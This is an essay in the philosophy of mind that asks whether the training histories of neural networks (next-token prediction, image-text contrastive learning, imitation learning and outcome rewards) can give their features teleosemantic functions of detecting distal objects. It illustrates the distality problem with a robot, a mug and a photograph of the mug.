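# Can multimodal, robotic and reward-based training give AI systems the function of detecting things in the world?

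## What is it for a system to have the function of detecting something?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that use function to explain how one thing can represent another. Roughly, a state inside an animal represents predators if it has the function of detecting predators, and it has that function because of past natural selection or learning. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske worked out early versions in the 1980s, mostly with living things in mind.

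Artificial neural networks have histories too, since engineers train them on large bodies of data, and philosophers now ask whether such a history can also give a network's internal states functions. Doubts usually start with language models, because a model trained only to predict text has encountered only text, and it is at least unclear how a state inside it could have acquired the function of detecting mugs or rain. Many current systems have also learned from captioned photographs, recordings of people steering robot arms, or rewards for completing tasks. Whether any of this training gives a system the function of detecting things beyond its input signals depends on what it is to have such a function.

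The theories are meant to explain content. The content of a state is what it represents, and so what would make it accurate or inaccurate. Whether a belief that today is sunny is true depends partly on the weather and partly on the fact that the belief is about sunshine. The same weather might make that belief true but a belief that today is hot false.

### From a mug to an output

Suppose a robot with one camera faces a blue mug on a table. The mug's glaze absorbs some of the light from a lamp and scatters the rest, which is mostly blue. A lens focuses some of the scattered light onto the camera's sensor, and the camera converts the amount of light reaching each point on the sensor into a grid of numbers, called pixel values. These go into a neural network, where they activate a feature, which is a pattern of activity that varies with something and can affect the output. Here the output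 might be the word "mug" or a movement of the gripper. Philosophers call the mug distal because it is far back in the causal chain, and they call the light or pixel pattern it causes proximal.

Some facts about the mug drop out on the way. In the simplest model of a camera, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, derive from the geometry of a pinhole, a point at horizontal position X, vertical position Y and distance Z lands on the image at

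x = f · X/Z, y = f · Y/Z,

where f is the focal length. Double X, Y and Z together and the image coordinates stay where they were. A mug twice as big and twice as far away therefore casts the same outline, and a good photograph of a mug, at the right distance, can come very close to doing so.

If the feature is active, it is more likely that a mug is on the table, that bluish light is entering the lens, that a certain pattern of charge has built up on the sensor, and that the pixel values form a certain arrangement. One state carries information about another, in the loose sense common in this literature, when the other causes it or the two reliably occur together. So the feature carries information about every link in the causal chain that leads to it from the mug, and about the output that follows. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make the point with a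 dog and the brain activity it causes. Many links lie between the two, including the reflected light and the image on the retina, and causation alone does not determine which of these is the content of the brain activity.

Landau and Keren also distinguish two uses of the word "representation". Engineers apply it to almost any internal encoding that a model can use, which is enough for their purposes. In the philosopher's sense, a representation has to be about something in particular, and showing that a feature correlates with the presence of mugs does not establish that the feature is about anything.

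### Functions and mistakes

A selected-effect function is an effect of a trait that explains, through past selection or learning, why the trait is still there. The usual example is the heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Pumping is its function because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping, which is why animals still have hearts. The sound is useful to doctors, but it isn't a function of the heart because it doesn't explain why people have hearts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the philosopher Karen Neander's stricter wording for bodily organs, in which an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of that type did that contributed to their owners' fitness and so caused natural selection to favour the underlying genes.

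Because the definition concerns the past, a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it defective. If a function were just something an organ can currently do, a stopped heart would have lost its function. Some philosophers prefer roughly that kind of definition, in which a part's function is its contribution to what the whole system does, and a few of them doubt that biology needs a notion of malfunction at all. Teleosemantics requires one, or something near it, because it explains a mistaken representation as a failure to perform a function. Functions can also lapse. A penguin's flippers are not for flying, although its ancestors' forelimbs were, so several defenders of the selected-effect view count only recent selection.

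*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that functions can come from natural selection, contribution to an individual's own persistence, or learning from feedback. On Shea's account, an outcome of behaviour counts as a success if past outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the disposition to behave that way. Learning from feedback is the obvious candidate for a neural network, though philosophers disagree about whether training a network is the kind of selection that can give it functions.

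A detection function is the function of entering a certain state in response to a certain thing. Neander calls this a "response function" and takes responding to be causal. For example, red things cause the visual system to enter a particular state, called RED. If selection favoured the visual system partly because it was disposed to do this, then the system has the function of producing RED in response to red, and RED represents that red is present. Similarly, the robot's network would have the function of activating a feature in response to mugs if mugs activated that feature during training and this helps to explain why training left the network with it.

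Functions can explain how a state misrepresents something, which causes alone cannot do. Suppose a state represented whatever causes it. Joan glimpses a small fox and forms the belief she usually forms about cats. Because the fox is among the causes of that belief, the belief must mean "a cat or a small fox", which makes it true. Every apparent mistake would count as correct for the same reason. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the content becomes an either-or. If Joan's state instead has the function of detecting cats, it still represents a cat when a fox causes it. The state misrepresents because it occurs when what it has the function of detecting is absent.

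A system can have the function of detecting something even if most of its detections are wrong. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) imagines vervet monkeys so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes prompt most of their eagle alarms. Their caution is useful because a missed eagle may kill a monkey, while a false alarm only makes it look up. Papineau argues that the alarm still means "eagle" because alarms only helped the monkeys when there was an eagle to avoid.

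Theories that appeal only to statistics have trouble with such cases. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, describe a predator that avoids bees and also avoids the harmless drone flies that look like them. Suppose each kind of insect triggers the predator's avoidance state 60 per cent of the time, and six in every ten insects it meets are drone flies. In 100 encounters, drone flies will then trigger the state 36 times and bees only 24. If a state represented whatever is most often there when it occurs, this one would represent drone flies, which would not explain why the predator avoids safe prey. Artiga and Sebastián point out that, on theories like this, killing some bees could change what an animal's mental state is about. The state's function does not change in that way with the number of insects nearby.

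A system can have the function of detecting something without understanding anything. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that these theories usually concern a condition more basic than grasping meanings or being conscious of them, one that understanding would presuppose. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models have states with content of their own, but expressly do not claim that these models know what their words mean. Papineau's examples of representation include edge detectors, early mechanisms in vision whose outputs other mechanisms use to build up whole objects, and an edge detector does not understand what an edge is. Many philosophers think that representation originates in consciousness. They could accept that an unconscious machine has a detection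 function, but would deny that this amounts to representation in the full sense.

### Four kinds of training

If learning can confer functions, it matters what a given kind of learning responds to. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to lower an error or raise a reward. Someone has to specify how to compute that error or reward and what to compute it from.

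In next-token prediction, the basic training of language models, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Training then changes the network's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. Computing this error requires no data other than the text. If the text reads "she put the mug on the" and the next word is "shelf", the error is the same whether the sentence is a true report or a line from a novel.

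Training on images and text often uses pairs, typically photographs with their captions. The network converts each picture and each caption into a vector, a long list of numbers. Contrastive training adjusts the network to move the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the aim as predicting whether an image and a text were paired in the training data. The error depends on pixel values, words, and the record of which images and texts were paired. A mug has usually played a part in producing a picture of a mug, but the error is calculated without any further input from the mug.

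Imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, is the standard way to train a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. An expert first performs the task, often by steering the robot, while a computer records what the camera took in and which action the expert chose at each moment. *HyperVLA* (2025), a paper about making such models cheaper to run, gives a simple version of the error:

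L = (â − a)²,

where a is the expert's recorded action and â is the action the network outputs for the same image and instruction. Whether the gripper ended up holding the mug does not appear in the formula. It enters only indirectly, through the expert, who presumably wanted the mug and moved accordingly.

An outcome reward depends on the results of the system's own actions. For example, a robot that tries to put a mug on a shelf might receive 1 if the mug is there at the end and 0 if it is not. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely in similar circumstances. Strictly, the reward depends on a reading of where the mug ended up, since a sensor, a person or a program has to report it.

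### The distality problem

Even if the robot has encountered many mugs, each mug that activated its feature did so through light and pixel values, so the feature responded to those as well. The distality problem is to explain why a state represents the distal object, such as the mug, and not a proximal link in the chain that causes the state, such as the pixel values.

Correlation favours the proximal link. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, put this in terms of probability. Let D be the presence of the mug, P the pixel pattern and R the activity of the feature. Typically P screens off D from R, which means that once we know whether the pattern is there, learning about the mug tells us nothing more about the feature:

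Pr(R | P and D) = Pr(R | P), and Pr(R | not-P and D) = Pr(R | not-P).

It follows that Pr(R | D) is a weighted average of Pr(R | P) and Pr(R | not-P). Since the pattern makes the feature more likely, this average cannot be higher than Pr(R | P). Suppose that a mug produces the pattern 95 per cent of the time, because a hand is sometimes in the way, and that the feature is active in 98 per cent of images with the pattern and 1 per cent of images without it. Then the feature is active in about 93 per cent of images with a mug, compared with 98 per cent of images with the pattern. Artiga and Sebastián argue that if a state represented whatever it correlates with best, activity in the part of the visual system that responds to faces would represent activity at an earlier stage of vision.

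Probabilities and causes may not be enough to fix content, however they are combined. Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories that use only these two, along with 240 hybrids of those theories. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could handle both.

Selection for a response to the distal thing is usually selection for a response to the proximal thing too, so functions may not provide the remedy that Artiga and Sebastián suggest. Dretske's example was an ocean bacterium that cannot live in oxygen-rich water. It contains tiny magnets, which pull it along the earth's magnetic field and so down towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby will make it swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. We would like to say that the magnets have then misrepresented where the safe sediment is. But selection favoured them for indicating safe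 sediment by indicating local magnetic north, and they still indicate local magnetic north correctly near the bar magnet. A second way of detecting the sediment, such as by its darkness, would not settle the matter, because one could still say that the bacterium's state has the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light".

People evidently represent distant objects at least sometimes, and not only the nearby signals that those objects produce. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object at a distance, since otherwise they would not walk over and try to sit on it. Roche and Sober say that a theory can allow some states to be about nearby signals, but that it goes too far if it implies that no belief is ever about the external world. A theory must also avoid the opposite error of choosing a cause that is too remote. The causal chain does not begin with the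 mug, because somebody put it on the table, and the feature does not represent that person.

If every mug-like pixel pattern in a network's training set came from a mug, any adjustment that strengthened a feature's response to mugs also strengthened its response to the pattern. Philosophers disagree about what further fact about the training history could determine which of the two the feature has the function of detecting. What counts as a mistake depends on the answer. When a robot is shown a photograph of a mug and the feature becomes active, the feature has misrepresented the scene if its function is to detect mugs. If its function is to detect the pattern, the detection is correct, even if the robot then tries to grasp the mug and its gripper closes on the photograph.

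## Which histories make the object, and not its signal, the thing detected?

Whether the robot's feature was mistaken about the photograph depends on why training left the network with that feature. Some philosophers look for the answer in how a thing and its signals cause an internal state. Others look at what had to be there for the resulting behaviour to succeed.

### Several routes to the same thing

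Dretske's magnetic bacterium has only one way of finding safe sediment, which is to sense magnetism. Dretske accepted that nothing determines whether the state of such a simple creature is about the sediment or the magnetism. In his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", he turned to creatures with more than one way of detecting the same thing. Garson sets out the reasoning in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* An object F produces two signals, S1 at the eye and S2 at the ear. Either signal is enough to put the creature into state R, so R is not about S1 or S2 in particular. F causes both signals, so it seems to be the only non-arbitrary candidate for what R is about.

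An opponent can still say that R has the function of detecting "S1 or S2". Dretske's answer depends on learning. In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound and can learn to recognise them by smell too. At any moment only a finite list of signals will trigger R, but the list grows as the rat learns. If R has one content throughout the rat's life, that content can't be a list of signals, because any list will go out of date while the snake remains the source of the signals.

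One could reply that R's content might change during the rat's life, covering a short list of signals in spring and a longer one in autumn. Garson thinks Dretske invited this reply by speaking of meaning that stays the same over time, and prefers to put the point in terms of functions. The rat has a mechanism for producing R in response to whatever signals its learning recruits, but nothing in the rat has the function of producing R in response to a particular list.

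That is an improvement, but Garson's description of the function still mentions signals and not snakes. The smell might become a new cue for a rat simply because it tends to come with a sight or sound that already triggers R. Snakes would then have played no part except as the usual source of both cues. To connect the growing list of cues with snakes, we need some further fact about the history, presumably that rats with bad cues got bitten or wasted time hiding.

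According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is controversial whether a capacity to learn new cues solves the distality problem. The encyclopedia also raises the difficulty that if only a creature that learns can misrepresent things, an animal's inborn perceptual systems could never be wrong, which is hard to believe. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning and constant meaning does not establish that misrepresentation is possible.

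In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske put more weight on what a state does. As Stich summarises the account in a review of the book, an internal state C indicates that condition F holds, but at first has no particular effect on what the animal does. Conditioning then links C to a movement M. For example, if a pigeon gets grain for pecking a key when a lamp is lit, the state that indicates the lit lamp soon makes it peck. C has come to cause M because it indicates F, so it now has the function of indicating F.

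Dretske's account gives a reason to care whether anything in a system uses a state, and whether it does so because of what the state indicates. But it does little to settle whether the state detects the object or the signal. The pigeon's state indicates the lamp by indicating a pattern of light on the retina, so one could equally say that it gained control of the pecking because it indicates that pattern. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to join correlation and function fails, although parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

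### The signal as a means

Neander accepted that a visual system has the function of responding to light as well as the function of responding to objects. In her view one of these functions serves the other. In the version of her 2017 theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a perceptual state R represents the distal thing C, and not some proximal signal P, if two conditions hold:

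1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

Toads illustrate the second condition. Ancestral toads benefited from responding to certain patterns of light because that was how they responded to worms, and not the other way round.

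Neander also has a strict notion of responding to one property and not another, which Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* explains with the same toads. When a worm crawls past, T5(2) cells in a toad's midbrain fire, and the toad then usually tries to catch the worm. The cells would also have fired at a piece of cardboard of the right shape moving in the right way, but not at food with a different shape. So the worm makes them fire because it is small, elongated and moving parallel to its longest axis, not because it is a worm or food. On Neander's theory, the cells detect a thing with that shape and motion. This is a fairly thin description of a worm, but it describes something in front of the toad, not anything in the toad's eye.

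The philosopher Peter Schulte objected in 2018 that Neander's second condition can imply that a state represents something too far removed from the senses. Suppose an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so selection favours toads that snap at these insects only when they are red. Responding to red is then a means of responding to potassium, and the theory implies that the toad's state represents something rich in potassium. But Neander held that perceptual states represent surface features such as shape and colour, because the science of vision explains how the brain extracts such features from light. Garson concludes that she must either change the theory or accept that perception can represent hidden properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics question whether the second condition is consistent with her basic idea.

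The insect example is less of a problem than it seems if we only want to know whether a state is about something beyond its signals. Garson points out that redness and richness in potassium are both properties of the insect. Philosophers call the question of which property of a thing a state represents the vertical problem, and it comes up only once they agree that the state is about the thing. Similarly, one could be unsure whether a robot's feature detects mugs or only things with handles, while being quite sure that it detects something on the table.

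Neander's first condition needs more attention for artificial systems than for toads. Responding to light can be a means of responding to worms only if responding to worms helps explain why toads have the visual systems they have. It clearly does, because toads eat worms. If a system's history did not favour responding to the distal thing, responding to the signal would not be a means to anything further, and the second condition would not apply.

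### Constancy

Schulte's own proposal relies on constancy mechanisms, which produce the same internal state for the same property of an object even as the signals reaching the senses change. An object 1 centimetre high takes up about 2 degrees of a toad's field of view when nearly 30 centimetres away, and 32 degrees when less than 2 centimetres away. The toad's T5(2) cells respond in both cases. No single retinal pattern normally precedes their firing, so Schulte argues that the object itself is the only cause present every time.

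Schulte argues that a perceptual state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive one. On this view, the cells detect an object's real size, which is one property. The obvious objection is again that they detect "this retinal pattern, or that one, or that one", but those patterns can only be listed. If two causes are equally natural, as redness and richness in potassium are in the insect case, the state represents the more immediate one, which is redness.

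Garson finds this less satisfactory than Dretske's treatment, because a constancy mechanism is one way of getting from many signals to one state, usually within a single sense, and Dretske's argument already covered every way of doing so, including combinations of sight, sound and touch. Garson also considers the rule about naturalness ad hoc, because Schulte added it to stop the theory from giving the wrong contents, whereas Dretske relied on the observation that some creatures keep learning new cues. Schulte replies in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022) that these criticisms are mistaken.

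Balthazar raises two other difficulties and regards the first as minor. A population might have eyes that can compensate for changes in lighting but live where the light never changes. A given colour would then produce the same signal at the eye on every occasion that matters to selection, so that signal is as good a candidate as the colour for what the system detects. Schulte's argument therefore works only if the signals vary during the history that gives the system its functions. A robot that learns to grasp under a single lamp, from a single camera position, would have the same kind of history, however well its network might handle other lighting later.

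The other difficulty comes from the physics of light. To a first approximation, the amount of light that a surface sends to the eye is

light at the eye = illumination × reflectance,

where reflectance is the proportion of light that the surface reflects. Balthazar imagines a white surface with a reflectance of 1 beside a grey one with a reflectance of 0.5. Under an illumination of 6 units, they send 6 and 3 units to the eye. If the illumination falls to 3, they send 3 and 1.5. The white surface in dim light now sends exactly as much as the grey surface did in bright light, so a visual system can't tell white from grey by the amount of light alone.

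According to an early hypothesis, vision deals with changes in lighting by treating the brightest region in view as white and grading everything else relative to it. This works in Balthazar's example, where the white surface puts the system into the same state before and after the light dims. But a relation within the signal also stayed the same, because the light from the white surface was the brightest in view both times, and twice as bright as its neighbour. This relation was present whenever the state correctly tracked a white surface, so the distal surface isn't the only cause present every time.

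Suppose the white surface receives 3 units of illumination and the grey one receives 9. The white surface then sends 3 units to the eye and the grey one sends 4.5, so the grey surface puts the system into its state for white. This is an illusion if the state's function is to detect white surfaces, but it is not a mistake if its function is to detect the brightest region of the incoming light. The same question arises for the photograph of the mug.

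Schulte could answer that whiteness is a more natural property than being the brightest region. Balthazar doubts this. Being the brightest region is a relation, but it is not a disjunction, and colour involves relations too. An electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's present orbital and a vacant one. In a material with vacant orbitals 2.2 and 3.0 electronvolts above the occupied ones, electrons absorb light at around those energies and the rest passes on towards the eye. The material's colour therefore depends on the size of these gaps, not on how much energy an electron has by itself. Appealing instead to reflectance, as a single property of the surface, is open to the complaint that reflectance is disjunctive, because quite different physical arrangements can give two surfaces the same reflectance. These include electron gaps in one material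 and microscopic structures that make light waves interfere in another.

A version of Balthazar's point holds for every neural network. Once the parameters are fixed, and if no randomness is involved, the activity of a feature in response to a single image is a function of the pixel values:

R = g(P).

All the images that activate the feature therefore share at least one proximal property, since they all belong to the set for which g gives a high value. Varied training images make this set harder to describe but do not eliminate it. The pixel arrays that activate a good mug feature will come from mugs of every size, seen from every side and in every light, along with some photographs and a few oddities. It is difficult to see how anyone could say what most of these arrays have in common without mentioning mugs. Balthazar's example has an unusually simple signal. Schulte has a better case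 for calling the distal thing the more natural candidate when the signal is as hard to describe as the mug feature's.

### What had to be there for the behaviour to succeed

Millikan and Papineau start instead from how a representation is used. On Millikan's theory, one part of a system, the producer, makes a representation, and another part, the consumer, responds to it. In a frog, the visual system produces a signal and the mechanism that controls the tongue consumes it. Frogs still have this mechanism because it fed earlier frogs. The signal represents whatever it had to correspond to for the mechanism to feed those frogs in the usual way, which was frog food. It represents food rather than retinal images or reflected light because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, neither of those will feed a frog.

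Suppose a consumer responds to R with behaviour B, and has the biological purpose of achieving some end E. According to Papineau, R then represents the condition C that ensures that B leads to E, even if something other than C usually causes R.

Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* uses dragonflies to answer an objection to this. A dragonfly has a set of neurons that stay silent until a small target crosses the right part of its visual field. When they fire, the dragonfly changes course, and it catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time. The objection is that a pattern of light on the retina also helps to explain this success, because without the light the neurons would not have fired. Artiga replies that we should take the firing as given and ask what else the dragonfly needed in order to succeed. It needed a mosquito in the right place. The light contributed by making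 the neurons fire, which has already been taken as given.

In terms of probability, this is the reverse of what happened on the input side, where the pixel pattern P screened off the mug D from the feature R. Let E now be a successful grasp. Roughly speaking,

Pr(E | R and D and P) = Pr(E | R and D).

Once the feature is active, the grasp's success depends heavily on whether the mug is there and, if it is, very little on which pixels activated the feature. Suppose that grasps succeed 90 per cent of the time with a real mug and never with a photograph, and that one in ten occurrences of the pixel pattern comes from a photograph. Given only the feature and the pattern, the chance of success is 81 per cent. Given the feature and the mug, it is 90 per cent. So the mug predicts success better than the pattern does, even though the pattern is the better predictor of whether the feature is active.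 The mug has this advantage because success here consists in holding a mug. It would not automatically have it if success consisted in producing an output that matched some record.

One worry about explaining content by success is that success has too many conditions. An infected fly might kill the frog, and so might a nearby crow. Neander argued that on Millikan's theory the frog's signal should therefore represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan answered that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing signals that correspond to such a specific condition only if it were sensitive to something that carried information about infection and crows, and it isn't. This answer seems reasonable, but it means that content depends on what the producer can detect as well as on the consumer. Oxygen and gravity are easier to exclude, since the frog needs them whether or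 not the signal occurs.

Success also has a long series of effects. A frog catches an insect, swallows it, digests it and eventually reproduces, so one could describe the insect as a stomach filler or a source of nutrients. Papineau picks out the effect that is specific to a component. If the frog catches an insect but fails to swallow it, something other than the tongue mechanism is at fault. The tongue mechanism's specific function is to catch flying insects, so its signal represents flying insects. Artiga thinks that looking at the consumer rules out proximal signals but leaves the vertical problem unsolved, because its prey's being nutritious, being small and being a mosquito all help to explain a dragonfly's success.

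The philosopher Paul Pietroski objected to such theories with a story about creatures called kimu. Their only predators, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a state that red things cause, and they enjoy being in it. Every morning they climb a hill to look at the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, so the mutation spreads. Approaching red things helped the kimu only by getting them away from snorf, so Millikan's theory implies that the state represents a place free of snorf. But it seems natural to say that the state represents red, and Pietroski observes that the kimu would eagerly walk up to a red flag planted among the snorf.

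Papineau replies that we are probably imagining more than the story contains. If the kimu had general vision, which also helped them find apples or avoid blood, the condition that ensured success across all these activities might well be redness. If the state only gets them out of the valley, it isn't so strange to say that it represents safety. So the number of uses a system makes of a state affects how specific its content is. This is relevant to artificial networks, where many later computations may draw on the same feature. Papineau also allows for consumers whose purpose is to produce further representations, such as the mechanisms that use the outputs of edge detectors.

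Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, suggests that the input and output sides can be compatible. Neander requires a thing to cause the state that represents it. Collier instead requires the state to have the function of varying with the thing. A toad's T5(2) cells then represent both a worm-shaped object and prey. The first content helps explain how the toad's brain processes an image, and the second helps explain why it is appropriate for the toad to snap. The cells also fire at a red earthworm that toads find distasteful, so the first content can be accurate when the second is not. Neander would object to giving the cells two contents.

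Shea's 2018 theory is closest to Millikan's and Papineau's but does not sharply divide producers from consumers, so it is easier to apply to highly interconnected systems. It starts from outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this requirement, but one that also responds to light barely meets it. The outcome must also have been stabilised by evolution, contribution to survival or learning from feedback. Shea calls producing such an outcome a task function, and allows that design can sometimes replace stabilisation.

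The system must achieve the outcome by means of internal states that stand in useful relations to the world. Often the relation is correlation, which Shea defines very loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, p carries correlational information about q whenever

P(q | p) ≠ P(q).

Every link in the causal chain from the mug to the robot's feature meets this definition, and Shea narrows these down to the condition that directly explains how the system achieved the outcome. Pixel patterns correlate with successful grasps because they correlate with mugs, so the mug explains the success more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Shea's theory may inherit the problem of overly specific contents, and reports that some critics find its requirements too weak to distinguish systems that represent things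 from systems that don't.

### Four tests for a training history

These arguments suggest four questions about any training history: whether the signals varied, what the corrections depended on, how the system uses the feature, and whether the signal or the thing ever occurred without the other.

A system passes the variation test if the same thing reached it through varied signals while it was acquiring its functions. For example, a mug might have appeared at different distances, from different sides and in different light, or been touched as well as seen, with the same feature responding each time. Balthazar's population under constant light shows why the variation must have occurred during that history, and why the ability to cope with it is not enough. Dretske's 1986 argument also requires that the system be able to keep acquiring new cues.

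The correction test is whether the errors and rewards that shaped the system depended on the thing itself or only on another signal. One way to apply it is to imagine that the thing had been different while every recorded signal stayed the same. If the system would still have received the same corrections, they depended only on the signals. By contrast, a frog that snaps at a painted fly stays hungry however realistic the paint is, so its correction depends on more than how the fly looks. Applied too strictly, the test would exclude much of what animals learn, because rewards such as a sweet taste also reach the brain through signals. It is fairer to ask how closely the correcting signal depended on the thing at the time, and whether it could show that the system's input had been misleading.

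A feature passes the use test only if later processing uses it because it carries information about the thing. A feature that correlates with mugs but affects nothing does not pass. Changing the feature and watching the output can show that the network uses it, but not why. The reason lies in the network's history, as in Dretske's claim that conditioning connects a state to a movement because of what the state indicates. A network might use its mug feature because mugs matter to the task, or because some regularity in the training data happened to correlate with the feature.

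The separation test is whether the signal ever occurred without the thing, or the thing without the signal, in a way that affected what training retained. Collier explains the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection for a trait and selection of a trait. There was selection for the heart's pumping but only selection of its thumping sound, because silent hearts would have helped their owners just as much. Cases where two traits or conditions actually separated are evidence about which one was selected for. Suppose that some of the mug-like images a robot receives come from photographs, and that its grasps at these fail. Training can't make it respond differently to identical pixel values, but it can favour features that use more information, such as how the image changes as the camera moves. The failed grasps would then be part of why the network has those features.

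None of the theories strictly requires actual separations. Nobody thinks that frogs must once have tried to live on reflected light, because it is clear enough what would have happened to them. Still, when the signal and the thing never came apart, everything depends on what would have happened if they had, and for an artificial system this may be far from obvious. The theories differ more over the other tests:

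| Theory | Variation | Correction | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, 1986 | Required, along with the capacity to learn new cues | Learning must recruit cues because they go with the thing | The state must help to determine output |
| Dretske, 1988 | Not required | Reward must link the state to behaviour because the state indicates the thing | Required |
| Neander | Not required | Responding to the thing must help to explain why the response was kept | Only indirectly, as a reason why the response was worth keeping |
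| Schulte | Required, during the history itself | As for Neander | As for Neander |
| Millikan and Papineau | Not required | The consumer's success must have depended on the thing | Required |
| Shea | A range of inputs must lead to the same outcome | The thing must directly explain why the outcome succeeded | Required |

Neander's and Schulte's requirement for correction is easier to meet than Millikan's and Papineau's. Suppose a supervisor looks at the table and tells the robot whether it has correctly reported a mug. Success for the robot means agreeing with the supervisor. Responding to mugs might still explain why training kept the feature, because that was how the robot came to agree. That could be enough on Neander's theory. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, whether the feature has the function of detecting mugs would depend on what its consumer is for. If the consumer's purpose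 is only to agree with the supervisor, it doesn't strictly need a mug to be there.

The verdicts can also differ in the other direction. Suppose a robot learns from the results of real grasps, but always with the same mug, lamp and camera position. It passes the correction test easily, and it also passes the use test if its movements depend on the feature because mugs were there to grasp. Millikan and Papineau could then say that the feature represents a mug, or at least something graspable, and that it misrepresents when the robot reaches for a photograph. Schulte could not yet say so, because the signals never varied. Dretske's 1986 argument would not apply either. It would be hard to apply to any network that stops learning when its training ends, unless the cues acquired during training are enough.

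## Is training a neural network a history of the right kind?

When engineers say that a neural network learns, they mean that a program repeatedly changes numbers in the network to reduce an error. Whether this process can give the network's features any function, such as detecting mugs, depends on whether it counts as selection, as learning, or as carrying out somebody's design.

### How gradient descent changes a network

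Most of a network's parameters are weights, which determine how strongly the activity of one unit affects another. They start at small random values, as *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) explains, and a procedure called gradient descent then adjusts them. At each step the training program computes the error C on some examples and works out how quickly C would rise or fall if each weight were slightly larger. This rate of change is the gradient. The program then replaces each weight w with

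w − η · dC/dw,

where η is a small positive number that controls the size of the step. A weight goes down if increasing it would increase the error, and goes up if increasing it would reduce the error.

Suppose the robot's mug feature has activity a, which is 1 for images of mugs and 0 for other images. The output is w · a, and the label y is 1 for a mug and 0 otherwise. Let the error be

C = (w · a − y)².

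If w starts at 0.2 and η is 0.1, an image of a mug gives a gradient of −1.6, so w rises to 0.36. A second mug image raises it to 0.488. An image without a mug doesn't change w, because the output is already 0. The weight grows because the feature is active when the label is 1.

Training also changes the earlier weights that produce the feature. If v is one of these,

dC/dv = (dC/da) · (da/dv),

and in this example dC/da = 2(w · a − y) · w. If w were 0, so that the output did not depend on the feature, the error would not change v at all. Gradient descent therefore shapes a feature only through the feature's effects on the output. This should please philosophers who think that content depends on use, since the error can't have shaped a feature unless something later in the network was already using it.

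### Retention without copying

On the traditional selected-effect theory, only things that belong to a line of copies can get functions from selection. For example, zebras may have stripes because stripes deterred biting flies and striped zebras left more offspring. A network's weights do not reproduce, and each step of training overwrites the old numbers with new ones.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that the restriction to copies is arbitrary. On Garson's theory, a trait's function is the activity that caused it to reproduce more, or to last longer, than alternatives in the same population. Philosophers accept the traditional theory because it distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, explains why traits exist and allows for malfunction. Garson argues that a theory that also counts lasting longer has the same three advantages.

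Garson's main examples come from the brain. In *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (2012), he describes experiments in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for the first few months of life. In a normal cat, about 80 per cent of cells in the visual cortex respond to either eye. In these kittens, the vast majority responded only to the eye that could see. Kittens raised in complete darkness kept most of the cells that respond to either eye, so disuse doesn't explain the change. Connections from the two eyes seem to compete, possibly for a chemical that synapses need to survive. Synapses don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau use selection of this kind, and learning from rewards, to explain how animals can represent things their ancestors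 never encountered.

A trait does not gain a function just by helping its bearer last longer. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but their hardness has no function. Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population, since the erosion of one makes no difference to the others. Critics then raised the case of rocks that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain. Garson now requires the members of a population to affect one another's prospects by using common resources, and rocks don't use resources.

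Weights don't obviously do so either. Some computer models of the brain keep the total strength of the inputs to each neuron constant, so, as Garson notes, strengthening one connection weakens the others. Ordinary gradient descent has no such rule, but weights affect one another through the error. Suppose two features are active for every mug and feed the same output. If the first already brings the output to 0.9, the gradient on the second feature's weight is only a tenth of what it would be at an output of 0. One could think of the remaining error as a resource that the first feature has mostly used up.

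The comparison is strained, because a weight that receives no correction stays where it is, whereas a synapse without its chemical dies. The comparison works better for networks trained with weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight that does nothing to reduce the error then shrinks towards zero, while others persist because they help reduce it. Still, Garson offers the theory as an account of biological functions, not of artefacts, so applying it to a network extends it.

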